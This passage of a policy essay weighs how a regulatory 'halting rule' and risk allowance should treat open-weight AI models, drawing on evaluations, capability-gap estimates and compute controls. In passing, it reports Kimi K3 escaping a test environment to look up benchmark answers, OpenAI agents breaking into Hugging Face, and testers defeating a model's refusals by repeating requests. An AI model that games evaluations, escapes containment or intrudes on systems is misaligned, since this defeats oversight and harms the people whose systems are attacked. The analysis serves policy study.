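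The charge depends on a forecast that covers many years. A regulator could revise it annually and return part of it if the hazard fell faster than expected. But if the hazard turned out higher, the regulator could only take the difference from the allowance left for other models, and after exhaustion there would be none left. This is a good reason to set the original charge near the high end of the estimates.

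### Whether the hazard of published weights falls

D's hazard could fall because defenders keep improving while D stays the same. Software companies fix the flaws D can find, and they can use newer models to find the rest before attackers do.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the fix reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users had not yet received. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would shorten the time such attacks work, but other dangers have no equivalent remedy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up in general, because biological weapons appear much easier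 to develop than to defend against.

The hazard could also rise, as it can for a closed model, and D's users can fine-tune it as well. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that built-in safeguards hardly slowed its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by repeating the request a few times. An attacker using V4-Pro can also afford many failed attempts. A long simulated attack on a computer network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that got further.

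A regulator might assume that the hazard from hacking will halve every few years while the hazard from biological weapons stays constant, and add together the amounts of the risk allowance that each uses up.

### The value of being able to withdraw

Economists have studied decisions of this kind since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development cannot be undone. They found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry similarly concluded that year that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

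To apply this to AI, suppose a developer can publish a new model or keep it closed. The model provides 12 units of benefit a year if open and 10 if closed. It has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it will cause 40 units of harm in its second year unless someone withdraws it. Nobody can tell whether it is dangerous until the end of the first year.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value over two years |
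|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 12 + 12 − 0.2 × 40 | 16 |
| Keep it closed and running whatever happens | 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 40 | 12 |
| Keep it closed, withdraw it if dangerous | 10 + 0.8 × 10 | 18 |
| Keep it closed, then withdraw it if dangerous or publish it if safe | 10 + 0.8 × 12 | 19.6 |

A developer that compares only the first two rows will publish. But the power to withdraw adds 6 units to the value of a closed model, because there is a 20 percent chance that the developer will give up 10 units of benefit to avoid 40 units of harm. Waiting a year before deciding is better still. Publishing immediately would be best only if the open model provided more than 15 units a year, 50 percent more than the closed one.

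The power to withdraw is worth nothing if nobody learns anything in the first year, or if the government would leave a dangerous model running anyway. It is worth less if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model.

### How long a withdrawal helps

Open models usually catch up with closed ones within months. If an open model matches a closed model N months after the closed model's release, withdrawing the closed model prevents misuse for at most about N months, and for less time if the closed model has already been out for a while.

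Suppose all of model A's hazard comes from misuse and an open model matches A four months after the government withdraws it. The withdrawal then avoids 0.0016 of hazard, or 8 percent of the allowance. If no open model had caught up, it would have avoided 24 percent in a year. The open model would also raise the floor from 0.0001 to as much as 0.0005 a month, which would use up to 30 percent of the allowance each year.

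Estimates of the gap depend on what researchers compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and Epoch AI use different indexes of overall ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both measure hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

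| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
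| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The true gap is probably longer than the shortest of these figures. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would explain why these models do worse on private ones. Its four-month estimate would also rise to six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than a closed one to count as having caught up. And closed developers do not release all their best models, so they may have reached a given score earlier than the public record shows.

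AISI's tests are biased the other way, toward understating open models, because its researchers made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The researchers also warn that the results don't show whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

If the government had never let Claude Fable 5 return after the June 2026 order, the withdrawal would have kept that level of general ability from the public for less than five months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and that model scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. A permanent withdrawal might have delayed the spread of Fable 5's hacking ability for longer.

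A halt that also covered open developers would lengthen the gap. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. An effective global ban on more capable open releases could make the benefit of a withdrawal last as long as the ban.

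A few months can help even without such a ban if approved defenders keep access to the model and use the time to repair software.

### Making future releases less dangerous

Nobody can lower D's hazard by changing D, but developers can make the next open model less dangerous before they publish it.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued, even though nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

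Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the published version on 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase over Kimi K3.

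One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as programming. Another is that Moonshot made the cuts too late to remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training.

Filtering training data from the start can work better for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that several small models trained without text related to biological weapons resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, and that the filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. The results also come from models with 6.9 billion weights, and a much larger model might work out more of the missing material for itself.

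Filtering by one developer also does little if others don't follow. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the same hacking tasks, so an attacker could download that model instead.

Developers can also stage a release, first offering the model through their own servers and publishing the weights later if nothing goes wrong. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of the model from this period. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a similar 12-day interval.

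That is very little time to learn anything. In August, after the weights were published, K3 drew attention for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If the first stage had lasted three months, Moonshot could have considered this before deciding whether to publish. A longer first stage would also give the regulator some evidence to base the charge on. For either purpose, somebody needs the authority to stop the second stage, because nobody can act on bad findings if the publication date is fixed.

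### Hosting companies and computing clusters

Governments can limit the use of models that are already public by regulating the computers that run them, since most people have to rent hardware or access to use the largest ones. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

A government could require hosting companies to identify their customers, watch for misuse and stop serving a listed model when the allowance runs out. If half of D's hazard passed through hosting companies in cooperating countries, and these requirements removed 80 percent of that half, the floor would fall by 40 percent, from 0.0001 to 0.00006 a month. The reduction would be smaller if the most dangerous users moved to foreign hosts or bought their own chips.

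Developers could help by writing these duties into their licences. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, K3's licence already places special commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model, even though its weights are public. A similar clause could require those companies to stop hosting the model when a regulator declares the allowance exhausted.

The international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would go further by tracking the chips themselves. It would ban anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 H100 chips provide. H100s are common in data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether monitored chips were training new models or running existing ones.

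Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than Kimi K3 needs at 4 bits per weight. The model would fit at 3 bits, which takes 1,050 gigabytes, so an owner willing to accept some loss of quality could run it without telling anyone. Smaller open models would fit easily. The limit would do more to restrict how many copies a person could run than to stop them from running one, so it suits dangers that grow with the volume of use.

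The agreement lets people keep running existing models, so it would mostly keep the floor from rising. To lower the floor, inspectors would also have to recognise banned weights, including compressed and fine-tuned versions, on chips that are allowed to run other models. In an earlier, broader plan from the same institute, Barnett and Scher proposed a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems. They listed which computers to monitor afterwards as a question for further research.

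### The case for open release

A charge on open releases would discourage a practice with real benefits. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released all of it. None of them has to depend on a foreign company that might raise its prices or close the service.

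AISI points out that organisations can run open models privately, without sending their data to the developer, and that some safety research, including work by its own researchers, requires access to the weights. Open models also provide a stable base because the provider cannot change or retire them. This permanence would have spared users the loss of GPT-4o, but it also makes withdrawal impossible.

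Another argument for publishing weights is political. If only a few companies control the best models, they gain power over everyone who depends on them, and publishing weights spreads that power. This also complicates the argument about irreversible choices, because a company that keeps its model closed for a year might become so dominant in that time that publishing later would not restore competition.

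Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster, and notes that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week while a hospital cannot.

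Most of Mozilla's examples involve small or specialised models that add almost no catastrophic risk, so a charge based on hazard would be almost zero for them. The conflict is over the most capable open models, where both the benefits and the hazard may be large.

Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure is marginal risk. They examined several kinds of misuse and found that earlier studies mostly hadn't measured it. On their view, a regulator shouldn't count attacks against a new open model if people could carry them out just as easily without it.

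That is a sound principle for deciding how much to charge, but a halting rule changes the baseline. While model A is available, an open model that helps with the same attacks may add almost no hazard. Once the government withdraws A, attackers who relied on it can use the open model, and all of that hazard comes from a model that nobody can withdraw. Moonshot justifies publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that it is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but a government could withdraw those. The charge for an open release should therefore be based on what it adds to the older open models and ordinary tools that would remain after a full withdrawal.

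Under this comparison, the first open model at a new level of ability would use much more of the risk allowance than later ones of the same kind. Developers would have a reason to wait for somebody else to go first, which would at least slow the rise in the floor.

### The incentive to publish weights

A halting rule rewards developers for publishing their models' weights if it withdraws only the models that the government can withdraw. Closed model B and open-weight model D are equally hazardous, but the rule withdraws only B when the allowance runs out.

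Suppose that a closed model earns its developer $100 million a month until the allowance is exhausted and the government withdraws the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it can earn $20 million a month from support and related services for the three years that the model remains useful. With a year left before the allowance runs out, keeping the model closed would earn $1.2 billion and publishing it would earn $720 million. With six months left, keeping it closed would earn $600 million. The developer would then earn more by publishing, which would add a permanent hazard when little of the allowance is left to cover it.

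Some policies already treat open models more leniently than closed ones. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Charging at release would remove much of the advantage, but the result depends on whose allowance is charged. Under a shared allowance, D's charge of 0.0035 would bring forward the withdrawal of all closed models by about three months. The publisher's own model would stay in circulation while its rivals lost theirs sooner, so the charge could make publishing more attractive.

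Separate quotas work better because publishing would take 0.0035 from the publisher's own quota, as much as running the same model with closed weights for almost three years. A developer without that much left could not lawfully publish. A company about to close down might not care about its quota, so the law would also need penalties for publishing without permission, and they would have to be severe because no later order could undo the release.

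A halting rule does not bind a developer in a country that stays outside it. If Moonshot published another open-weight model, it would face no penalty, but a regulator in a participating country would still have to count the added hazard against the allowance and withdraw that country's closed models earlier.
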